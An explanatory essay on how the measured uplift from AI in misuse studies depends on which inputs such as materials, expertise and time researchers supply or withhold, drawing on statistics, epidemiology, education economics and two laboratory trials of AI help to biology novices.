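# Why measured AI uplift depends on which complementary inputs are held fixed

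## What an uplift study measures

Uplift is how much AI changes a person's or group's performance compared with a stated alternative, such as ordinary internet search. Researchers measure it with an uplift study, an experiment in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. The design comes from medicine, and economists and psychologists borrowed it long before chatbots existed. Researchers have since used it to study AI in programming, legal work, customer service and teaching. Much of the recent interest comes from worries about misuse, chiefly that AI could help people with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

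Results on AI misuse can look contradictory, with large gains on some tasks and none on others. This is partly because people also need equipment, information, skill and time to finish a task, and the study's designers decide how much of each the participants get. Depending on those decisions, the same AI can make a large difference or hardly any.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that leading organizations define "uplift" in conflicting ways. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human performance involved. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier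 AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because it suggests a positive result, while some studies find no gain. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the AI misleads people.

### Two arms and one task

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps beginners complete a task within a day. They recruit 100 beginners and randomly split them into two groups, or arms. One arm gets the AI, and the other, the control arm, does not. Both arms usually have ordinary internet search. Everyone attempts the same task under the same rules. Judges who do not know which arm a result came from then score it against a criterion the researchers fixed beforehand.

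Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the arms to the AI. If people chose for themselves, the keener or more able ones might pick the AI, and they might have done better anyway. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to medicine's standard checklist for reporting trials, explains that random assignment removes this selection but does not guarantee identical groups. One arm may still have more talented people, though only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large an effect chance is likely to have.

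The control arm sets the baseline for measuring uplift. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies. The experts described controls ranging from basic internet search to help from human experts. An AI that adds a great deal to a search engine may add little to a good tutor, so readers need to know the comparison to interpret an uplift figure. Keeping the control arm free of AI is also hard because many everyday tools now include it. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so some of the measured effect may come from participants' expectations of it.

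The success criterion has to come first because the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find a significant difference by chance. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the AI has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name a single primary outcome before they collect any data.

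### Difference and ratio

Say that 2% of the control arm succeeds and 8% of the AI arm does. These rates are invented. There are two common ways to state the uplift:

- As a difference, it is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.
- As a ratio, it is 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

The AI looks powerful if we use the ratio, because it quadruples the chance of success, but weak if we use the difference, because six more of every 100 people succeed with it and 92 still fail. Both descriptions are correct. Someone worried about a thousand people each making an attempt should probably care that successes rise from 20 to 80. For any one beginner, though, failure is still by far the most likely outcome.

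Each measure also depends on the control arm in its own way. If half the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2 however good the AI is, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Ratios are therefore largest and least stable on the hard tasks that misuse researchers tend to study.

Hopewell and colleagues want every trial with a yes-or-no outcome to report both the ratio and the absolute difference, partly because doctors and patients tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found both figures in only 8% to 20% of trial reports. Reports of uplift also tend to give only the ratio. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* leads with the finding that non-experts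 were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. A fivefold ratio could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%, which would call for very different reactions.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Keep the rates of 2% and 8%, and suppose that each arm had 50 people. The rates then rest on one success without AI and four with it, and one lucky participant could shift either figure a good deal. A confidence interval puts a size on that uncertainty. It is a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For a difference between two rates, a common approximation is:

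difference ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n is the number of people in each arm. In the example, the square root is about 0.043, so the interval extends 8.5 points either side of the estimate, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 14.5. A similar formula, applied to the logarithm of the ratio, gives an interval for the ratio. Both intervals are rough with so few successes. The table compares the small study with two larger ones, and all three are invented.

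| People per arm | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 6 (−2.5 to 14.5) | 4 (0.5 to 35) |
| 500 | 10 | 40 | 6 (3.3 to 8.7) | 4 (2.0 to 7.9) |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 (−1.7 to 1.7) | 1 (0.4 to 2.4) |

With 50 people per arm, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the researchers would report a null result, meaning they did not detect a significant difference between the arms. Their best estimate is still a fourfold gain, and with ten times as many people and the same success rates, that gain would be significant.

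Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI raised success from 2% to 8%, researchers using a standard exact test with 50 people per arm would detect the increase less than one time in ten. With 500 per arm, they would almost never miss it. Researchers often aim for 80% power. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) stresses that studies with this power will still miss a real effect of the assumed size one time in five.

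For a given sample size, reducing false positives also reduces power. Kelly and colleagues propose replacing the 5% threshold with 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. By the usual approximation, a study with 80% power at the 5% threshold has only about 50% at the stricter one. That loss may be acceptable when the danger is hype about productivity, but it is harder to defend in misuse research, where missing a real uplift is probably the worse mistake. Kelly and colleagues recommend recruiting more people to compensate, but participants are expensive, and the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants.

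A significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis that AI has no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Researchers who want to show that AI makes no difference need another method, such as equivalence testing. They decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval, conventionally a 90% one, falls within that margin. With a margin of three percentage points either way, the study in the table with ten successes in each arm passes, since its 90% interval reaches only about 1.5 points on either side of zero. But the same data are compatible with AI doubling or halving the success rate. When few people complete a task, researchers need much less data to rule out a large difference in success rates than to rule out a large ratio.

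For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) planned a laboratory trial of large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots) on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect close to a doubling. Active Site, which ran the trial, reasonably concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The finding is also specific to the models available at the time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues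 (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that newer models give more accurate advice.

That trial also shows a floor effect, which is a failure to detect a difference because almost nobody in either arm succeeds. A larger sample can help, but if success is rare enough, no affordable sample will be large enough. AI may help people get much further through a task, but if nobody finishes, a pass-or-fail score for the finished product gives both arms zero. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a RAND trial with 157 participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder simulated attacks with or without AI. The easiest attack left room for a difference to appear, and novices with AI completed it 18 percentage points more often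 than novices without, though the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

One remedy is to score the steps along the way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small laboratory pilot, recommends several well-defined measures of success at key points in the procedure. Researchers can do this and still follow the advice to choose one primary outcome if they name that outcome first and treat the steps as supporting evidence. Pilot runs also help, since they can show before the main study that a task is too hard or too easy for everyone.

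### Benchmarks and red-team studies

AI companies' safety evaluations also include benchmarks, which do not measure uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the AI answers alone. It costs little to run, and anyone with access can rerun it on a new model, whereas each new uplift study needs new participants. But because no person takes part, a benchmark score does not show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out good advice. An uplift study can still use benchmark questions if people answer them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 biology novices worked on questions and computer tasks from established benchmarks, using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models.

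In a red-team study, people play an attacker and judges score what they produce. Only some of these studies have a comparison group. Suppose a team with AI writes an attack plan that earns seven points out of ten. If a similar team with only a search engine also earned seven, the AI added nothing. If that team earned two, the AI added most of the score. Without the second team, nobody can tell how much the AI added, although the exercise may still expose a danger that the developers had not thought of. If the organizers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, the exercise is also an uplift study.

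### Who uses the results

AI companies use uplift studies to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many have published safety frameworks that commit them to act when evaluations show that a model has crossed a certain level of risk. Governments have also begun to ask for such evidence. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming among the methods that providers can use under the EU's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report publicly on their safety evaluations. The UK's AISI commissioned the RAND trial on cyberattacks, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide.

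Readers often see an uplift figure without the study conditions behind it. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that the documents companies publish with their models rarely make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning task. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be made public.

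Four inputs besides the AI affect a study's result most. Materials are the physical things a task requires, such as laboratory equipment, supplies and computers. Access is which AI system, information and targets participants can reach, including whether the AI refuses to answer them. Expertise consists of subject knowledge and AI skill, which is the ability to get useful work out of an AI system and notice its mistakes. Time is how long participants have before researchers stop counting successes. More of any of these can increase the effect of having AI, or reduce it by substituting for the AI.

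## Complementary inputs and what it means to hold them fixed

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to give a result. For a farm, the inputs might be land, seed and labor, and the result a quantity of wheat. For a person attempting a task in an uplift study, the result is the chance of success:

chance of success = f(AI, expertise, materials, access, time)

Here f stands for whatever rule links the inputs to the result, which nobody knows exactly for a real task. Uplift compares f with and without the AI, and the other four inputs have to take some value in both cases. Changing any of those values can change the uplift.

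Rothman and Greenland (2005) use a light switch to make a similar point in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Turning the switch works only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb is good. Someone who tested switches during a power cut would find that they do nothing, but the same switches might work every time once the power was back.

### A task with three steps

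Suppose that to finish a task, a person must have the know-how, obtain the materials, and do the hands-on work correctly. Without AI, the chances of success at these three steps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, which are invented numbers. Suppose also that success at one step does not change the chances at another, so the chance of finishing the task is the three chances multiplied together. AI raises the chance of having the know-how from 0.3 to 0.9 and, for now, does nothing else.

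If the researchers supply the materials, that step becomes certain:

- Without AI: 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15
- With AI: 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45

If participants have to find the materials themselves, far fewer finish:

- Without AI: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015
- With AI: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045

Now suppose the AI also helps people find the materials and raises their chance of getting them from 0.1 to 0.2. The success rate with AI becomes 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09.

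| Materials | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply them | 15% | 45% | 30 | 3 |
| Participants find them, and AI does not help | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants find them, and AI doubles their chance | 1.5% | 9% | 7.5 | 6 |

The AI gives the same know-how in the top two rows, but the difference is ten times larger when researchers supply the materials, because ten times as many people can use it. The ratio stays at 3 because a shortage of materials lowers the results in both arms by the same proportion.

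The bottom row breaks this pattern because the AI now helps with two steps and its effects multiply (3 × 2 = 6). Researchers who supplied the materials would not measure the doubling. If the bottom row describes the world outside the study, their 30-point difference is four times the true difference, and their ratio of 3 is half the true ratio.

Researchers might still have a good reason to supply the materials, because a threefold rise in success is easier to detect when success rates are higher. By the usual approximation, a study needs about 33 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 45%, but about 500 per arm for a rise from 1.5% to 4.5%. Few research teams can recruit a thousand people for a laboratory task.

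The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose the 10% of people who can find the materials all have the know-how already, perhaps because knowing the subject tells them where to look. Half of them get the hands-on work right, so 5% of people succeed without AI. With AI, it is still 5%, because the AI gives know-how only to people who cannot get the materials, so the uplift is zero. If researchers supplied the materials to everyone, they would measure an uplift of 30 points, as before.

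### Complements and substitutes

An input is a complement to the AI if uplift rises when people have more of the input, and a substitute if uplift falls. To tell which it is, researchers measure success rates with and without AI at a low and a high level of the input, then compare the uplift at the two levels.

Whether an input is a complement to AI or a substitute for it can depend on whether researchers measure uplift as a difference or as a ratio. When AI affects only know-how, supplying materials raises the difference from 3 points to 30 but leaves the ratio unchanged, so materials are a complement by the difference and neither a complement nor a substitute by the ratio. When AI also helps people find materials, supplying them raises the difference from 7.5 points to 30 but lowers the ratio from 6 to 3, so materials are a complement by the difference and a substitute by the ratio. Both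 labels are reasonable, because supplying materials does part of the AI's job but also lets more people benefit from the rest of its help.

The same reversal appears in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example from a study of lung cancer. Among people not exposed to asbestos, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers, so smoking added 0.84 percentage points and multiplied the risk by 8.6. Among people exposed to asbestos, the risk was 0.67% for non-smokers and 4.5% for smokers, so smoking added 3.8 points but multiplied the risk by only 6.7.

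They also point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Let p be the success rate with neither AI nor extra materials, a the rate with AI only, m the rate with materials only, and b the rate with both. If the two do not interact on the difference scale, then b = a + m − p. If they do not interact on the ratio scale, then b = a × m ÷ p. Both equations can hold only if (a − p)(m − p) = 0, which means that either the AI or the materials had no effect. So saying that AI and materials "interact" without naming the scale tells the reader little more than that both matter.

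VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales but regard the difference as more relevant to public health. Their example is a drug with only 100 doses available. It raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25, but the doses would cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against misuse. In the three-step example, a company that kept its AI away from 100 people would prevent 30 successes if those people had the materials and 3 if they did not, although the ratio is 3 in both cases.

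An input that does the same job as the AI is a substitute on either scale. Suppose everyone in the study has a mentor who raises know-how to 0.8, and people with both a mentor and AI reach 0.9, no better than with AI alone. If the researchers also supply the materials, 40% succeed without AI and 45% with it. The uplift falls from 30 points to 5, and the ratio from 3 to about 1.1, even though the AI hasn't changed. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe the medical equivalent. Some patients would have developed a disease anyway through another set of causes, so a study that compares people with and without one particular cause underestimates what that cause can do. They warn that this can even make a true cause look like no cause.

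### When only the weakest input counts

In the three-step example, an improvement at any step raises the chance of success. With a strict bottleneck, a project gets only as far as its weakest input allows. Suppose the same numbers now represent the share of the project that each input can support: 30% for know-how, 10% for materials and 50% for hands-on work. The project gets 10% of the way before it runs out of materials. If AI raises know-how to 90%, the project still stops at 10%.

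If researchers supply the materials, the project gets 30% of the way without AI, limited by know-how, and 50% of the way with it, limited by hands-on work. An AI that raised know-how only to 50% would have done just as well. If people find their own materials and the AI doubles what they can find, the project gets 20% of the way, and all of that gain comes from the materials.

| Materials | Three independent steps: chance of finishing | Weakest input: share of project done |
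|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply them | 15% → 45% | 30% → 50% |
| Participants find them, and AI does not help | 1.5% → 4.5% | 10% → 10% |
| Participants find them, and AI doubles the figure | 1.5% → 9% | 10% → 20% |

The two columns measure different things, so only comparisons within a column make sense. From the top row to the middle row, the difference shrinks to a tenth of its size in one column and disappears in the other. Someone who knew the result with materials supplied could not predict which would happen without knowing how the inputs combine. Real tasks probably mix the two rules. Skill can often make up for poor equipment, but not for having no equipment.

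### Four ways to treat an input

Researchers can supply an input, cap it, withhold it or let participants adjust it. They often combine these approaches in one study. For example, they might supply the materials, cap the time, withhold expert help and let participants decide how much to practice.

Supplying an input means giving every participant as much of it as the task requires, so the study measures what AI adds for people who already have it. Supplying a complement tends to raise the measured uplift, and supplying a substitute for AI, such as a mentor, lowers it.

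A cap, such as a budget or a deadline, lets participants use any amount of an input up to a limit. If a budget gave people in the three-step example a 40% chance of getting the materials, 6% would succeed without AI and 18% with it. A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it, so it can hold back one arm more than the other. With the same budget, participants with AI might quickly work out what to buy and run out of money, while those without AI never get far enough to spend theirs. A larger budget would then help only the AI arm.

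Withholding an input means that no participant gets it. If the input is essential, both arms score zero and the study has a floor effect, so researchers usually change what counts as success, for instance by scoring a written plan instead of a finished product. Withholding a substitute for the AI, such as access to an expert, makes the AI's uplift look larger because participants without the AI have fewer other sources of help.

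An input is no longer held fixed if participants can adjust it, and the two arms may end up with different amounts. People with AI might look for more materials because the AI suggests where to find them, or ask colleagues for less help because they trust the AI. The measured uplift then includes the effects of these choices. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) warn that random assignment doesn't control what happens to the arms afterwards, and advise researchers to guard against later differences that could bias the result. That is good advice for differences unrelated to the AI, such as one arm working in a better room. But if the AI caused the difference, whether to prevent it depends on what the researchers want to know.

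### Constant inputs and total effects

Economists who study schools have dealt with this problem for a long time. In 2003, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin distinguished the effect of changing one school input while all others stay constant from the total effect once families and schools have adjusted the others. In the notation of the production function, write x₀ for the other inputs that people use without AI, and x₁ for those they use with it:

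- Effect with other inputs constant = f(AI, x₀) − f(no AI, x₀)
- Total effect = f(AI, x₁) − f(no AI, x₀)

In the three-step example, if AI doubles the chance of finding materials, the effect with other inputs constant is 3 points and the total effect is 7.5 points. People can also adjust in ways that reduce the total. If people with AI rely on it and practice less, their chance at the hands-on step might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, succeed, compared with 1.5% without AI. AI has made them less likely to succeed, though it would have tripled their chances if they had practiced as much as before.

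Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013), in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*, found evidence of such adjustment in an experiment in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. The researchers compared 100 government-run schools, chosen by lottery to receive a grant of about $3 per pupil for things pupils use directly, with 100 schools that got no grant. The schools spent most of the money on notebooks, writing materials, workbooks and classroom charts, many of which parents can buy themselves.

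In the first year the grant was a surprise, arriving about two months into the school year, when parents had already done most of their buying. Household spending hardly changed, and pupils in the grant schools scored about 0.085 standard deviations higher than the others, a small gain. In the second year parents expected the grant, and field reports describe them waiting to see what the school would provide. They cut their own spending by about 76 cents for each dollar of the grant. The researchers estimated a second-year effect on test scores of 0.02 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

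If parents offset 76% of the grant, pupils received only 24% of the extra materials, and 24% of the first year's gain is 0.02, which matches the second-year estimate. This match is weak evidence, though, because the 95% interval around the second-year estimate runs from −0.06 to 0.10 and so includes the first year's gain. The evidence that parents cut their spending is much stronger than the evidence that the grant stopped working. Das and colleagues also note that parents may have changed other things, such as the time they spent helping their children, and do not claim that household spending explains the whole decline.

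They found a similar pattern in Zambia, where the government gave every school the same well-publicized grant, so smaller schools got more per pupil. Families offset almost all of the variation, and pupils whose schools got more per head did not improve faster. Schools that received less predictable money from their district had higher scores, by about 0.10 standard deviations for a typical sum of just under $3 per pupil. Nobody assigned these funds at random, so the schools that received them may have differed in other ways, which makes the Zambian data weaker evidence than the Indian lottery.

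Das and colleagues point out that when a study finds a school input has no effect on test scores, the input may be useless, or families may have cut back on something else in response. They could tell these explanations apart only because they had collected data on household spending. An uplift study that lets participants adjust their inputs is ambiguous in the same way unless the researchers record which inputs each arm used. Most uplift studies are probably closer to the first year of the grant than to the second, since participants who learn only on the day of the study that they have AI can do little to rearrange the rest of their work.

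### Component causes and support factors

Epidemiologists reached a similar idea by asking why the same cause seems strong in one population and weak in another. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed that diseases arise from sets of component causes. Each set produces the disease when all its components are present, but usually no single component is enough alone. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, illustrate this with phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. Doctors prevent the disability by changing the diet, but because almost everyone eats a diet high in phenylalanine, whether a person gets the disease seems to depend entirely on their genes.

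Rothman and Greenland conclude that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complementary causes are in the population, even if the biological mechanism is the same everywhere. The three-step example behaves the same way. If one person in ten can get the materials, the AI adds 3 percentage points to the success rate of the whole population. If the materials become cheaper and half of all people can get them, it adds 15. Uplift can therefore rise fivefold with the same AI, so an old estimate can go out of date even if nobody updates the model.

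Rothman and Greenland also describe two farmers who raise chickens. Yellow shanks appear only in birds that have the right genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain develops yellow shanks, so the farmer thinks the trait is genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Each farmer credits whatever varied on their own farm. Similarly, researchers who supply materials to everyone and vary the AI will find that AI makes the difference, but they would find that materials make the difference if they gave everyone AI and varied the materials.

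A success therefore cannot be divided between its causes. In the three-step example, 45% of people succeed when they have both AI and a supply of materials. Without the AI only 15% would have succeeded, so two-thirds of the successes depended on AI. Without the supply only 4.5% would have succeeded, so 90% depended on the supply. The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the successes needed both. It is correct to say that AI was responsible for two-thirds of the successes, but other causes can be responsible for many of the same successes.

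Cartwright and Hardie (2012), in *Evidence-based policy*, apply the same thinking to government programs. They use "support factors" for the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect, and they borrow their account of causes from the philosopher John Mackie. Mackie (1965) gives the example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit could not have started the fire without other conditions, such as something flammable nearby. It was a necessary part of the combination that started the fire, though other combinations can also burn a house down. AI can play the same part in completing a task. It is rarely enough without other inputs, and people can often succeed without it.

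In a review of Cartwright and Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy*, Weinberger (2014) explains that they want policymakers to establish three things before copying a program: that it worked somewhere, that it can play the same causal role in the new place, and that its support factors are present there. The second condition failed when a program that had improved infants' health in Tamil Nadu by educating their mothers did not work in Bangladesh. Cartwright and Hardie suggest it failed because mothers-in-law, not mothers, decided how Bangladeshi families shared out food.

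The third condition failed when California reduced its class sizes. The state hoped for gains like those in Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment in which smaller classes raised reading scores. The education research organization WestEd notes that all the STAR teachers were certified and that the schools had enough classrooms. California was short of both teachers and space, and Cartwright and Hardie count its program as a failure.

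Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) later estimated that, with other factors held constant, reducing class size by ten students in California raised a school's average scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. But the program also changed who was teaching, since schools had to staff the extra classes. Todd and Wolpin's distinction fits this case because the effect with teacher quality held constant was positive, while the total effect depended on which teachers the schools could find.

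Weinberger's main criticism is that a list of support factors does not show how much the effect changes when one of them changes. If California had had enough teachers to run the program but fewer per student than Tennessee, nobody could have worked out from the list how much smaller the gain would be. The two tables above illustrate this. Materials are a support factor in both, but making them scarce leaves a tenth of the difference under one rule and none of it under the other. So a list of conditions can help rule out a claim of uplift where an essential input is missing, but is a poor basis for estimating the size of the uplift where all the inputs are present to some degree.

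### Is this only external validity?

A skeptic might say that all of this is the old problem of whether a result from one study also holds for other people or places, known as external validity. Every trial faces it, and researchers usually deal with it by adding a sentence of caution near the end of the paper.

The skeptic is right that we don't need a special theory of AI to explain why uplift figures vary. Deaton and Cartwright show that the average effect in any trial depends on how support factors are distributed among the participants. Two populations will have the same average effect only if their support factors have the same net effect on average. They give the example of paying families cash on condition that their children go to school. The 29 estimates of the effect on attendance, from a range of countries, run from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four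 are positive.

Holding some inputs fixed also does little harm to generalization. Deaton and Cartwright point out that cash payments work in many countries because many countries have schools and clinics, and parents who want the money. Similarly, an input that nearly every potential AI user has, such as an internet connection, probably doesn't need to be discussed.

External validity is usually a question about places and people that researchers find as they are, such as whether a country has working clinics. In an uplift study, the researchers decide how much of each input participants get. Two teams could recruit from the same pool in the same week, test the same AI, and report uplifts of 30 points and 3 points because only one of them supplied the materials. Neither result would cast doubt on the other, since the teams measured different quantities. The statement of the result should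 therefore include how each input was treated, because a general warning about other settings does not cover this.

Deaton and Cartwright also argue for asking how to adjust a result for a new setting, not just whether it holds there, because a result that doesn't hold can still be useful. In the three-step example, whether the result holds depends on whether uplift is expressed as a ratio or a difference. When participants have to find their own materials, the ratio is still 3, but the difference is no longer 30 points.

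Adjustment has limits, however, when the researchers have supplied an input that the AI would have helped people get. Suppose they measure a rise from 15% to 45% with materials supplied, then learn from another source that only one person in ten can obtain the materials. If the steps are independent, they can calculate that success outside the study would rise from 1.5% to 4.5%. But if AI doubles people's chance of getting the materials, the correct figure with AI is 9%. The researchers could not have learned this from their data, because no participant had to look for materials. A more representative sample would not help, because the calculation would be just as wrong for the study's own participants. The researchers would have to let people look for the materials, or a safe stand-in for them, and measure that step too.

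## Materials and equipment

The Active Site trial and a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory both gave every participant a working laboratory and the supplies the task required, so neither can show whether AI would help someone get those things. How much this matters depends on whom the results are meant to describe.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post that Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

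The team randomly gave 77 people the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 people the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three form the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The primary outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three.

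Both arms had the same fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught safety but gave no instruction in the techniques or the machines, and each task description set a goal without a procedure. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items. On the DNA task, people with AI made their first requests sooner, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate as people without it, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

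Hong and colleagues note that participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory. The tasks were separate, so a participant who failed to assemble the DNA still received ready-made DNA for the virus task. The researchers also note that the DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent, and caution that the results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

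Although the laboratory was well stocked, the researchers could provide only small volumes of DNA for the virus task. Because of this, after the trial they lowered the yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, based on what their own staff achieved. They did this before they knew which arm each result came from, which eases the suspicion that such a late change would normally raise.

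### Results and power

Five of 76 people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four of 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence, an AI-to-internet ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

The higher rates that the team had planned for came from simulations based on its pilot work, which gave a separate figure for each task:

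| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team's forecast for growing cells without AI was close. The DNA and virus tasks were far harder than the team expected, and it had expected AI to help most with the DNA task.

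At the expected success rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power. At the internet arm's observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which at rates this low is close to the chance of success.) By the usual approximation for the team's one-sided test, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people per arm.

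The clearest sign that AI helped came from growing cells, though the difference fell just short of significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% with AI against 63% without) and significant. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because having AI could have affected who dropped out, and the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

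The team fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, so that tasks with more successes could help estimate the effect on tasks with few. The estimated ratio for a "typical" task of this kind is 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues think the upper end probably rules out larger effects.

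That limit applies to a single task with the materials supplied, not to a project made up of several tasks. For a sequence of three tasks, the team's model estimates a success ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas a 1.42 ratio at each of three independent steps would give 2.9. One reason for the gap is that the steps were not independent. If they had been, the rates in the table imply that 1.2% of the internet arm and 2% of the AI arm would have passed all three. The actual rates were several times higher because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task.

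### The effect of supplying the DNA

The trial's counts show how much one supplied material can matter. Fourteen people with AI and nine without it succeeded at the virus task, a ratio of 1.5 in favor of AI. Only four of the fourteen and five of the nine also succeeded at the other two core tasks. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could start on the virus, so the others had failed at assembling DNA.

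In a project where each step depended on the one before, those people would have had no DNA to work with. If we count only the participants who could also assemble the DNA, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.8. The two figures involve the same people and the same AI, and differ only in whether the DNA is supplied ready-made.

Either ratio could easily be due to chance, and participants might have spent more time on the DNA if the next task had depended on it. But the comparison shows that a study's designers supply materials at the start and again whenever they let people continue after a failure.

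### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller experiment. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

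The researchers supplied the finished DNA construct, the equipment and every other component, and a technician checked beforehand that the task worked with them. Unlike participants in the Active Site trial, these participants did not have to choose materials from a longer list. Experts also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so both arms had access to some of the help that the AI would otherwise have provided.

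| Measure of success | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 | 1.3 |
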